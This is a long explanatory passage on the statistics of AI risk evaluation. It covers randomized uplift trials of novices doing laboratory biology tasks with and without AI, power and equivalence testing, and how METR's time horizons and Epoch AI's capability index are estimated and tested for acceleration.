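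Random assignment makes the two groups match only on average. If 20 of 153 participants were unusually good with their hands, about 10 would be expected in each group, but a split of 14 and 6 wouldn't be surprising. A trial's error bars account for this kind of luck, but not for failures of three assumptions that the comparison depends on.

The treatment, access to AI, must be the same for everyone who receives it. One person's assignment must not affect another person's result, as it would if a participant with AI passed tips to a friend in the control group. The control group also needs the tools people would use without the AI, such as search engines, because taking those away would make the AI look more useful than it is.

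### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The largest public trial of this kind in biology took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and gave them 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks without human guidance. The tasks used harmless materials and together modelled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off, and the other 76 to use the internet without AI. The staff who judged the results didn't know which group each sample came from.

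*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* reports that 4 people with AI (5.2%) and 5 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks, the preregistered primary outcome. The ratio of these rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The counts are so small that the ratio would have been 1.23 if one more person with AI and one fewer without it had finished.

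The AI group had a higher success rate on four of the five tasks. The largest gap was in cell culture, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without (p = 0.059, one-sided). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5% (p = 0.025). The result is therefore significant at the 5% level only if the analysis excludes people who dropped out or missed too many sessions. Including everyone is safer, because AI access could have influenced who kept attending, and the remaining people would then no longer be randomly split between the groups. The team also tested four tasks separately without correcting for multiple testing, which makes one low p-value weaker evidence of an effect.

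AI users finished the cell culture task about six days earlier than people without AI, and a larger share of them completed each of 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked. Results on different steps are not independent, as with the steps of a cyber range, so the team analysed the furthest step each person reached. This gave an 81% to 96% probability, depending on the task, that AI helped people get further.

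Because so few people finished, the team also fitted a hierarchical model to all five tasks after the trial, pooling them much as AISI's method pools an AI model's runs on different tasks. AI multiplies the success rate on a "typical" task by an estimated 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that the true ratio is above 1. (The upper end matches that of the earlier interval by coincidence.) The estimated ratio for completing all three core tasks is 1.32, compared with 0.79 from the raw counts.

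The statistical model gives the higher number because AI users did better on other tasks, and it assumes that AI's effect on one task is informative about its effect on others. Participants' chat logs give some reason to doubt this, because AI gave them usable instructions for cell culture but frequently gave wrong answers on the molecular cloning task. The other statistical models the team tried gave similar pooled estimates but differed on individual tasks, so the 1.42 is more trustworthy as an average than as a prediction for any particular task.

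### How many people a trial needs

The team had expected more people to succeed. Pilot simulations suggested that 18.8% of people would complete the core tasks without AI and 40.4% with it, a gap that about 75 people per group would detect with 90% power. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) expected 12% without AI and 27% with it. Only 6.6% of the control group succeeded. At that rate, the team calculates, the trial had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling.

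The standard approximation for the number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

where p₀ and p₁ are the success rates without and with AI. The value of z₁ depends on the significance threshold and is 1.96 for a two-sided test at 5%. The value of z₂ depends on the power and is 0.84 for 80%. If AI doubles the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, the squared term is 7.84, the sum in brackets is 0.176 and the squared difference is 0.00436. That gives about 317 people per group, four times as many as the trial had.

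| True effect of AI, starting from 6.6% | 5% threshold, 80% power | 5% threshold, 95% power | 0.5% threshold, 95% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles success, to 13.2% | 317 | 526 | 802 |
| Triples it, to 19.8% | 99 | 164 | 251 |
| Multiplies it by five, to 33% | 32 | 53 | 80 |

Trials of easier tasks need far fewer people. If 30% of the control group could do a task, 39 people per group would be enough to detect a doubling to 60%. But researchers who choose easier tasks learn less about the hard ones, which may be what stop most would-be attackers. Tracking intermediate steps, as the biology trial did, is a reasonable compromise.

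One of the trial's organisers puts its cost at $1.9 million in an account published by METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems. A trial with 317 people in each group would cost about $8 million if the cost rose in proportion to the number of people, but probably less because most of the costs are fixed. The organiser considers skilled staff a bigger constraint than money. Setting up and running the trial took four people more than a year.

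### Why readers drew opposite conclusions

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports "some confidence there was not a large effect" and signs of modest help, which gives some support both to readers who think the danger is exaggerated and to those who are worried. Sceptics can point out that slightly fewer people finished with AI than without it, and that both groups in the trial rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Worried readers can cite the higher success rates on four tasks, the estimate of 1.42 and the release of better models since.

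Much of the disagreement is about how large an effect has to be before it matters. As the table shows, 53 people per group are enough for 95% power to detect a fivefold increase, so the trial is strong evidence against an effect of that size. It is weak evidence against a doubling, so it doesn't settle the question for anyone who would worry about an effect that small.

According to METR, the trial's result surprised most experts and superforecasters and led several people to lower their estimates of the current risk somewhat. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged after respondents saw the trial's results and each other's forecasts. Some of this convergence may be due to respondents adjusting to each other's forecasts rather than to the trial's results.

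The forecasters also thought that a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. On that view, most of the uplift seen in a laboratory would not carry over into extra risk. But twice the risk of an outbreak is still a very large increase, so anyone who accepts the forecast should worry about uplifts well below fivefold.

Within the AI group, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture. The team takes this as evidence against a simple relationship between use and success, but it is weaker reassurance than it seems because the trial did not randomise how much people used AI. Participants who were struggling may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit. The interval for the odds ratio, 0.71 to 2.73, is also compatible with a large benefit.

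### Testing for equivalence

The formal way to show that an effect is too small to worry about is *equivalence testing*, and its usual form is two one-sided tests. Researchers fix a margin, say 10 percentage points. One test takes as its null hypothesis that AI raises the success rate by at least 10 points, and the other that AI lowers it by at least 10 points. If the data reject both at the 5% level, researchers can conclude that the true difference is less than 10 points in either direction. In practice they can simply check whether the 90% confidence interval lies wholly inside the margin. (The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each test leaves 5% in one tail.)

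In the biology trial, the AI group's success rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the group without AI. Newcombe's method, which combines the Wilson intervals for the two groups, gives a 90% interval for the difference of −8.3 to +5.4 points. This interval lies within a margin of 10 points, so the groups were equivalent by that standard, but it extends beyond a margin of 5 points at both ends.

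Assessing misuse risk requires only the test for the upper limit, because it doesn't matter if AI makes attackers less successful. METR gives 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift that a future trial might find, and the 2025 data comfortably rule that out. That may not be enough, because even an increase of 5 points from a starting rate of 6.6% would multiply the number of successes by about 1.8.

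Ruling out a smaller uplift takes a larger trial. If 6.6% of people succeeded with or without AI, researchers would need about 305 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that the uplift is below 5 percentage points, and about 1,900 per group to show that it is below 2 points. They also have to choose this margin before they see the data. Otherwise, someone who saw an upper limit of 5.4 points could then decide that only an uplift of 6 points would be worrying.

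### Which error to guard against

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that uplift studies should prioritise avoiding false negatives over avoiding false positives, the reverse of usual practice in behavioural science, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm. They recommend that researchers specify in advance the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, and design the study to have at least 95% power to detect it. They also recommend equivalence tests whenever a result is not significant, and lenient corrections for multiple testing.

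Their example of an effect of concern is a ratio of 5 or more, which is convenient because detecting it takes only 53 people per group at the biology trial's starting rate. But the threshold should depend on how much harm people are willing to risk, and a study designed to detect a ratio of 5 would usually miss a doubling.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines presented at a workshop, sets a significance threshold of 0.5% for new claims about AI's effects, because early false positives could set bad precedents for a young field. This stricter threshold makes trials more likely to miss real effects unless they include more people. With 76 people per group and a baseline success rate of 6.6%, a tripling of that rate would be significant 69% of the time at the 5% threshold but only 36% of the time at 0.5%.

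An equivalence test removes the conflict because, like the tests for an absent capability, its null hypothesis is that the model is dangerous. A stricter threshold then makes it harder to declare a dangerous model safe. A developer could therefore follow the guidelines' caution and still guard against misses by using the strict threshold to test its claim of safety, though it would need a larger trial to pass.

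OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports an early study of GPT-4 in which 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students completed written tasks about creating a biological threat. The study randomly assigned participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and GPT-4. Accuracy was higher with GPT-4, by 0.88 points on a ten-point scale among the experts and 0.25 among the students. The paper concludes that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift", which was too small to be conclusive.

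Critics' main objection to how OpenAI judged significance was that a correction in the analysis had made the threshold stricter, as Walsh (2024) describes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Such corrections make sense for a researcher who tests many outcomes and wants to avoid reporting a benefit that isn't there, but in a safety study they can hide a real effect. With 25 people in each group, a true difference of 0.8 standard deviations would be significant 79% of the time at the 5% level, but only 46% of the time at 0.5%, the Bonferroni threshold for ten tests. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest reporting both corrected and raw p-values, with effect sizes and intervals, so that readers can use the result however they weigh false positives against missed effects.

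### Written plans and laboratory work

Other trials of written work had very different results. In RAND's 2024 red-team study, 36 people playing attackers worked in teams of three to plan a biological attack, some with a chatbot and some with only the internet. Expert ratings of the plans showed no significant difference. Each team produced one plan, so the study had about twelve results to compare, not 36. Even if the teams had been split evenly, twelve results would have 80% power only to detect a difference of about 1.8 standard deviations, which is very large. Participants also had trouble with chatbots refusing their requests.

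Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 found much more uplift. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons, and they scored 63% on average with the model and 25% with only the internet, a ratio of about 2.5. The result contributed to Anthropic's decision to release the model under stricter safeguards. Vaccaro and colleagues criticise the existing studies by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta for inadequate samples, missing control conditions and inconsistent methods.

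The largest ratio comes from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* reports that non-experts using AI were almost five times more likely to write feasible protocols for recreating a virus than those using only the internet. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says AI-generated protocols have since proved feasible in a laboratory, and that models are up to 90% better than human experts at helping people troubleshoot experiments.

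AI made people nearly five times as likely to write a feasible protocol, but it made no clear difference to people who had to do the laboratory work. These results are compatible because they concern different outcomes, but that alone doesn't explain the gap. If success required a feasible protocol, and everyone who had one followed it equally well, people with AI would also be nearly five times as likely to succeed in the laboratory.

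Time may be part of the explanation. A person with only the internet might fail to write a good protocol in a short test but manage it over eight weeks of trial and error. Suppose 15% of people without AI and 75% of people with it could write one in a day, and that after eight weeks the figures were 80% and 95%. The ratio would have fallen from 5 to about 1.2, even before accounting for laboratory skill.

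It could be smaller still if the people who got a protocol only because of AI were less skilled at following one. There is also some evidence that the AI's advice was inadequate. In the biology trial, AI users first requested materials sooner than the control group but were no more likely to request the right ones.

The trials also used different models, participants and safeguards. According to Transformer, the institute's report mentions internal studies in which novices with AI did succeed at hard laboratory tasks. That doesn't establish uplift unless similar novices without AI fail at them, and in the biology trial many more of the control group managed cell culture than the team had expected.

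A direct comparison would randomise people once, score each person's written protocol, and then measure their performance in the laboratory. This would show how much of the AI group's advantage in written protocols carries over to laboratory work, and at which step the rest is lost.

No one appears to have published a laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a 2026 trial in which biologists with doctorates wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. They scored 0.64 with AI and 0.37 with the internet alone, and none of the plans was fully viable. The trial is evidence that AI helps experts with planning, but it doesn't show whether novices using the same model would do better in a laboratory than novices did in 2025.

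### What a trial measures when AI keeps changing

Companies release new models faster than researchers can run trials. According to METR, four frontier models came out during the biology trial, and participants gained access to two of them, on days 28 and 35. All AI users got them at the same time, so the comparison with the control group remained fair. But the trial measured the effect of having whatever the three companies offered that summer. It can't isolate the effect of GPT-5, which participants had only for the last weeks.

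Model changes that researchers don't notice are worse than those they do. *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 people who had experience running uplift studies. One described a model that began refusing more requests after an update, although its name stayed the same. If some participants take part before such a change and others after it, the trial mixes two treatments. The trial guidelines recommend pinning the model version, which protects the comparison but means the result goes out of date sooner.

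METR's organiser proposes running trials about twice a year and using them to check the cheaper tests that developers run on every model. Models would then go months without being tested in a trial, which he considers tolerable only when a developer can still tighten the safeguards after release. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest using past trials to predict a new model's uplift from its benchmark scores. However, there are few past trials to use, and the 2025 results show that benchmark scores can differ greatly from what novices achieve.

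### Skill with AI and contaminated controls

The result of a trial depends on both the model and the participants' skill at using AI. In the biology trial, everyone had four hours of training in using AI before being randomly assigned to groups, yet 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues expected little uplift among people who had never used generative AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. A developer deciding whether to release a model needs to know how much it will help people after years of practice, but a trial only measures how much it helps them at their present skill level.

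People in the control group can also use AI. In the biology trial, 4 of the 76 controls said they had occasionally used AI tools to study. If AI raised success by 10 points and these four had received its full benefit, the measured difference would have been about 9.5 points, so this much contamination hardly matters. If 30% of the controls had done the same, the difference would have been 7 points. People may not admit to breaking the rules, which is why the guidelines recommend tracking use with activity logs or similar tools.

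Researchers can correct for people who ignore their assignment. The usual analysis compares the groups as assigned, whether or not participants used AI. Dividing that difference by the gap in usage between the groups estimates the effect on people who use AI only when given access. If 80% of the AI group and 5% of the control group use it, and the overall difference is 6 points, the effect on these people is 6/(0.80 − 0.05), or 8 points. This assumes that being assigned to the AI group changes results only through use of the AI. That assumption could fail because participants know which group they are in, and someone denied AI might give up sooner or try harder to show they can do without it.

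The hardest choice is which tools to give the control group. The biology trial blocked even the AI summaries in search engines, so it compared AI with an internet that most people no longer use. This is the right comparison for measuring what AI as a whole has added. For a decision about one new model, the control group should have the AI that attackers can already get. But if each trial compares a new model only with the previous one, a large cumulative change can go unnoticed. For example, five generations that each multiplied success by 1.4 would together multiply it by 5.4.

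### Novices standing in for attackers

Researchers can't recruit terrorists, so they study students or professionals, and the results may not apply to real attackers. Participants in the biology trial worked four hours a day in an already equipped laboratory, on tasks that the team had separated and partly simplified. A real attacker would have to find materials and a place to work, but might also have more time, stronger motivation and help from others. These differences could make the estimate of AI's effect too high or too low. For example, more determined people might make better use of AI, or they might succeed without it and so gain less.

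The group tested also has to match the threat. AI that does little for novices could still help someone with years of laboratory experience who needs advice on one difficult step. METR's organiser thinks trials with teams of experts will be considerably harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. One of Paskov and colleagues' experts says that a study has to limit participants to a few routes to an attack, so finding no uplift on one route doesn't rule out uplift on another.

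Published trials may also be unrepresentative. Of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed with experts, three were unlikely to be published because of commercial or security concerns. If researchers withhold results because they are alarming, the public evidence will look more reassuring than the full record.

A trial of human uplift can miss the danger entirely if the AI can do the task without human help. For this reason, Vaccaro and colleagues recommend three conditions: people working alone, AI working alone, and people working with AI. RAND's cyber trial had no AI-only group, so only the later retest with an agent made it clear that the trial had measured how well people could use a chatbot, and that the agent, which a novice could start, was the more capable attacker.

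## Capability scores over time

Claims about growth in AI capabilities require many AI models scored on one scale, because test runs and trials describe AI at only one moment. Two widely cited scales are METR's time horizon, measured in hours, and the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a points scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. Both scores are estimated with statistical models, and some modelling choices affect the trend as well as the scores.

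### From test results to a time horizon

METR's test suite has about 230 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They take skilled humans anywhere from one second to more than 20 hours. METR pays professionals to do the tasks and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no successful timing, a researcher estimates one. Each AI model attempts each task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

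P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and h and β are numbers that METR estimates separately for each AI model. When t equals h, the probability of success is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope, β, determines how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. Solving the equation for t gives the horizon at any success rate p:

horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

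Suppose h is 12 hours and β is 0.6. These values are close to what METR found for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. For 80% success, 1/p − 1 is 0.25, and 0.25^(1/0.6) is about 0.099, so the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours. If β were 1, the 80% horizon would be 3 hours.

The formula also gives horizons that the data can't support. With the same h and β, the 20% horizon is 121 hours, but no task in the suite is longer than 30 hours. The 99% horizon is about 20 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, and a lead author on the original time-horizon study, writing for METR, estimates that measuring them would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each band of task length. Faulty tasks would have to be much rarer than 1 in 100, because if 2% of the tasks were broken, every model would have a 99% horizon of zero.

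A model with a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length can succeed consistently at some of them and fail consistently at others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which had a 50% time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

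METR calculates a confidence interval by resampling groups of similar tasks, then the tasks within each group, then the attempts at each task. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) notes that the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is high because Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, leaving few failures from which to estimate the limit of its abilities.

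### METR's audit of its own estimates

In March 2026 METR published an audit of these calculations, prompted by a mistake in its own code. The code penalised steep slopes (a technique called regularisation), which made every curve slightly too flat. Most tasks are shorter than a strong model's horizon, and the model passes most of them. A flatter curve can match those passes only if its 50% point moves to longer tasks, so the mistake inflated the strongest models' horizons. Correcting it lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

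A few careless errors on very easy tasks also flatten the curve, because METR chooses the curve that makes the observed results most probable. A failure where a curve predicted 99.9% success counts about ten times as heavily against that curve as a failure where it predicted 50%. When METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over 2 hours.

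METR also tried eleven other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, the results varied about 1.5-fold at 50% success and 2-fold at 80%. To compare the methods, METR left out one group of similar tasks at a time and checked how well each method predicted the results on that group. A logistic curve with one slope shared by all the AI models predicted best, which suggests there isn't enough data to estimate a separate slope for each model.

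| Analysis | 50% horizon of Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| METR's standard method | 11 h 59 min |
| One slope for all models | about 8 h 20 min |
| Correction for noise in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the noise correction | 5 h 20 min |

When METR dropped the 34 public tasks and kept only the private ones, which it has never published, most models' 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%. Almost all of that drop came from a few public AI research tasks, on which Opus 4.6 did much better than its predecessor. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that the drop simply shows how much a few tasks can affect the estimate.

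The noise correction addresses errors in the human times. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings are within about a factor of 3 of the task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of 4. The tasks with the longest recorded times are therefore disproportionately ones whose times were overestimated, so a model that solves them gets credit for too many hours. METR added extra noise to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero noise. The method is rough, and METR can't rule out a true reduction of anywhere from nothing to 60%. A simpler check, capping all tasks at 8 hours, lowered recent models' horizons by 10 to 15%.

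All the figures in the table lie within the published interval of 5 to 66 hours, and METR thinks the choice of tasks is a bigger source of uncertainty than the choice of analysis. But most of the alternative analyses lower the 50% horizon, so the 12-hour estimate is probably too high.

Errors of this size have a modest effect on a long trend. OpenAI's o1, an early *reasoning model* (one trained to work through a problem at length before answering), had a horizon of about 40 minutes in December 2024. Growth from there to 12 hours in February 2026 is 18-fold in 14 months, or a doubling every 3.4 months. With the noise-corrected figure for Opus 4.6 it is a doubling every 4.0 months. (METR found that the correction made little difference to models before late 2025.)

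The same errors can make progress appear to accelerate over a short period. Lee notes that the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 was twice that for GPT-5.2, released two months earlier. If METR had used only private tasks, and GPT-5.2's horizon had barely changed, the increase would have been about a fifth.

Changing the tasks can also change the slope of the trend line. In January 2026, METR enlarged its task suite, updated its testing software and remeasured the same models. METR (2026) reports that its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while those for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131.

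Equal steps on the scale may not be equally difficult either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) refitted the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. He found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, and rises almost steadily elsewhere. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The best models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2023 and 2024. That should have made the horizon grow faster then than afterwards, so the easy stretch can't explain why growth appears to speed up from late 2024.

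### Unrealistic tasks and few timings

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that the chart is too flawed to support any meaningful conclusion. He first objects that the tasks are unlike real work. A program can score all of them, they involve no other people or agents, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences. METR itself had rated the tasks for "messiness", or how closely they resemble difficult real-world work, and no model in the original study succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half.

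Witkin's second objection is to the human times. The original study had about three successful timings per task, from people recruited mainly through METR employees' professional networks. METR paid them by the hour, which rewarded slow work, but also gave them bonuses for speed. On a set of problems from METR's own code, the engineers who maintained that code were 5 to 18 times faster than the people METR had hired. Witkin adds that METR calculates its confidence intervals as if the human times were exact.

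METR did not comment before Witkin's article appeared, but it has addressed most of these points elsewhere. It accepts that its times are probably too long for an expert who already knows the project, and advises readers to think of a 2-hour task as one that would take a new employee or a freelancer 2 hours. METR also says that horizons differ by orders of magnitude between kinds of work. They are 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen than for software.

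METR's main reply about the trend is that its tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so errors in the human times have little effect on the doubling time. A worked example supports this. Suppose the human times are right for the shortest tasks but gradually become more inflated, reaching ten times too long for the longest. The tasks would then span a factor of only 1,000, and a model series that crossed the whole range would have made about 10 doublings instead of 13. A 7-month doubling time would really be 9.3 months, which is still very fast.

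This reply is much weaker for claims about recent acceleration, because those depend on the long tasks alone. If tasks labeled 40 minutes are labeled correctly but tasks labeled 12 hours really take 4, the growth from o1 to Opus 4.6 is 6-fold instead of 18-fold, and the doubling time is 5.4 months instead of 3.4. METR acknowledges that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in the estimates could distort how much progress sped up in 2025.

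Witkin also worries that some models had seen the answers in training, since many of the original tasks or their solutions were public. The private-task check partly addresses this for the enlarged suite, because most models' 50% horizons barely changed in that check.

More recent criticism uses data from inside AI companies. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues that OpenAI's and Google's records of their own AI use show far shorter horizons on real work than METR's chart suggests. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% success grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predicted. This is a stronger challenge than the complaint about realism alone because it also disputes the growth rate. But employees choose which work to give the AI, and they may hand over harder tasks as the models improve, which would lower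 the measured growth.

METR's older suite had by then stopped being useful for the best models. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was its next major update, in November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the new chart includes much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities still follow an exponential trend, but models are weaker on tasks that require judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

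### How Epoch AI combines benchmarks

A benchmark stops being informative once every good model scores near 100%. The ECI gets around this by combining many benchmarks of different difficulty. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method. They predict the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability, and σ is the same S-shaped logistic function that METR uses. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its capability.

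On the paper's original scale, GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65 and the older GPT-4o has 1.77. For a benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o. For an easy benchmark with a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1, it predicts 93% and 85%. Harder benchmarks separate strong models and easier ones separate weak models, and models tested on both kinds connect the two ends of the scale. The published index rescales these values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

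The paper fits its formula to 1,324 scores covering 179 models and 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Capability is estimated from these scores, so its meaning depends on which benchmarks are included. For example, splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight without adding information. A single number also leaves out differences between skills: Claude models do better than the formula predicts on a coding benchmark and worse on one that involves images. A rise in the ECI is evidence about a particular dangerous capability, such as help with virology, only if that capability rises with the others.

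Scores for older models have much wider error bars. Epoch AI gives the original GPT-4 a score of 125.8, with an interval from 114.6 to 132.7, and GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval from about 149 to 157. Anyone who says that progress has sped up is comparing the recent rate with an earlier one that is based on less certain scores.

### Which models count

Researchers usually fit trends only to models that set a record when they came out. This trend is worth measuring because danger depends mainly on the best available model, but leaving out the other models has side effects.

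A record score is partly due to luck. Suppose ten models are equally capable, and measurement error gives each score a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest score will on average be about 3 points above the models' true level, or roughly two and a half months of progress at 15 points a year. With only two models, the average excess is about 1 point. If companies release more models each year and the errors stay the same size, this excess grows, and some of the growth will look like acceleration. After a lucky record, models that are just as good are left out of the data because they don't beat it.

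Using only records also leaves little data. One Epoch AI analysis had scores for 149 models released over four years, and 17 of them set records. A period with many small records also gets more weight in the fit than a period with a few large ones.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) prepares each series of capability scores in four ways. The first uses the models that set records. The second uses the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set records. The third uses the best score available on each day. The fourth draws a straight line between successive records, so that more frequent releases don't by themselves look like faster progress. The main conclusions held under all four.

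These can only include models that someone outside the company has tested. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* covers a METR investigation that had access to Anthropic's unreleased models. On Anthropic's own version of the ECI, its models had improved since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that someone looking only at the public models could have argued for a single jump at Mythos, with no change in the rate before or after. In his view, the unreleased models rule this out. The same company's progress can therefore look like a single jump or a faster trend, depending on which models are in the series.

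### Testing for a bend

The simplest test for acceleration compares one straight line with two lines that meet at a *breakpoint*:

score = a + b × time + c × max(0, time − τ)

The slope is b before the breakpoint τ and b + c after it. Epoch AI fitted this model to its 17 record-setters, tried 5,000 possible dates for τ, and chose the one with the smallest sum of squared errors, 8 April 2024. The ECI rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year afterwards. A similar analysis of METR's time horizons found a smaller speed-up, of 40%, in October 2024.

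A bent line always fits at least as well as a straight one, because a straight line is a bent line with a bend of zero. *Information criteria* therefore add a penalty for each extra parameter. The Akaike criterion (AIC) is 2k − 2 ln L, where k is the number of parameters and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data under the fitted curve. The Bayesian criterion (BIC) replaces 2k with k ln n, where n is the number of data points. A lower value is better for both.

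| | Parameters | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 2 | 48.8 | 50.4 |
| Two lines | 4 | 43.6 | 47.0 |

The difference of 5.2 in AIC corresponds to an evidence ratio of e^(5.2/2), or 13.5, in favour of the bend. The equivalent ratio for BIC is 5.7. However, AIC is too lenient towards extra parameters when there are few data points. The standard small-sample correction adds 2k(k + 1)/(n − k − 1), which is 0.9 for one line and 3.3 for two, and this cuts the AIC ratio from 13.5 to about 4. Searching 5,000 dates for the best one gives the bent line a further advantage that counting τ as a single parameter may not fully offset.

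Epoch AI also resampled its data 2,000 times. Two lines scored better than one on AIC in 90% of the samples and on BIC in about 80%. The 90% interval was 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold for the speed-up and March 2023 to August 2024 for its date. The evidence therefore favours some acceleration, but its size and timing are uncertain. The analysis also doesn't show whether the change was sudden. Epoch AI notes that it didn't compare the two lines with a smooth exponential curve, which might also have fitted better than the single line.

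Breakpoint tests can also find accelerations that didn't happen. Ho and colleagues tried a simpler rule on simulated data, raising an alarm whenever the slope after the best breakpoint exceeded the slope before it by a set ratio. With moderate noise, and a doubling in the rate of progress that affected all models, the alarm came within two or three months. But when they simulated steady progress, the alarm went off 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record.

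Even if that rule caught every real acceleration, an alarm would multiply the odds of an acceleration by only 1/0.38, or about 2.6. Someone who thought an acceleration was 20% likely should then raise that to about 40%. Ho and colleagues recommend using the rule to decide what to investigate further, which is reasonable because a quick alarm with many false positives is more useful for monitoring than for settling an argument. When applied to the real scores available in late 2025, the rule found a break in April 2024 and a 1.95-fold speed-up, just short of their 2-fold threshold.

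### Predicting later models

A curve faces a tougher test when it has to predict data that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI applied this test to four measures in an April 2026 study: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and another built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

The study fitted eight curves to each measure: a straight line, a line that could bend once, a pair of separate lines for reasoning models and all other models, and five smooth curves that steepen at different speeds. The most extreme of these five is a hyperbola, which goes to infinity at a finite date. Because METR's horizon is expressed in logarithms, a straight line for that measure means a constant doubling time, and a steepening curve means a shrinking one.

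Epoch AI fitted each curve to the early models only (up to June 2024 for the ECI, for example) and measured its error on later models. It then added one more data point to the fit and repeated the process until the data ran out. It judged each curve mainly by its average error over the six months after each cut-off. Curves that fit noise in the past data tend to do badly on this test, so the test needs no formula to penalise complexity.

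Curves that allow acceleration predicted better than the single straight line on three of the four measures. Two separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the others, did best overall. Reasoning models started from a higher level and then improved about two to three times as fast. But several of the steepening curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, and Epoch AI concluded that it couldn't determine a growth rate. It judged which curves were effectively tied by removing one data point at a time, or a 10% block of the daily series, and checking whether the ranking changed. It describes this as an approximate technique, not a formal test.

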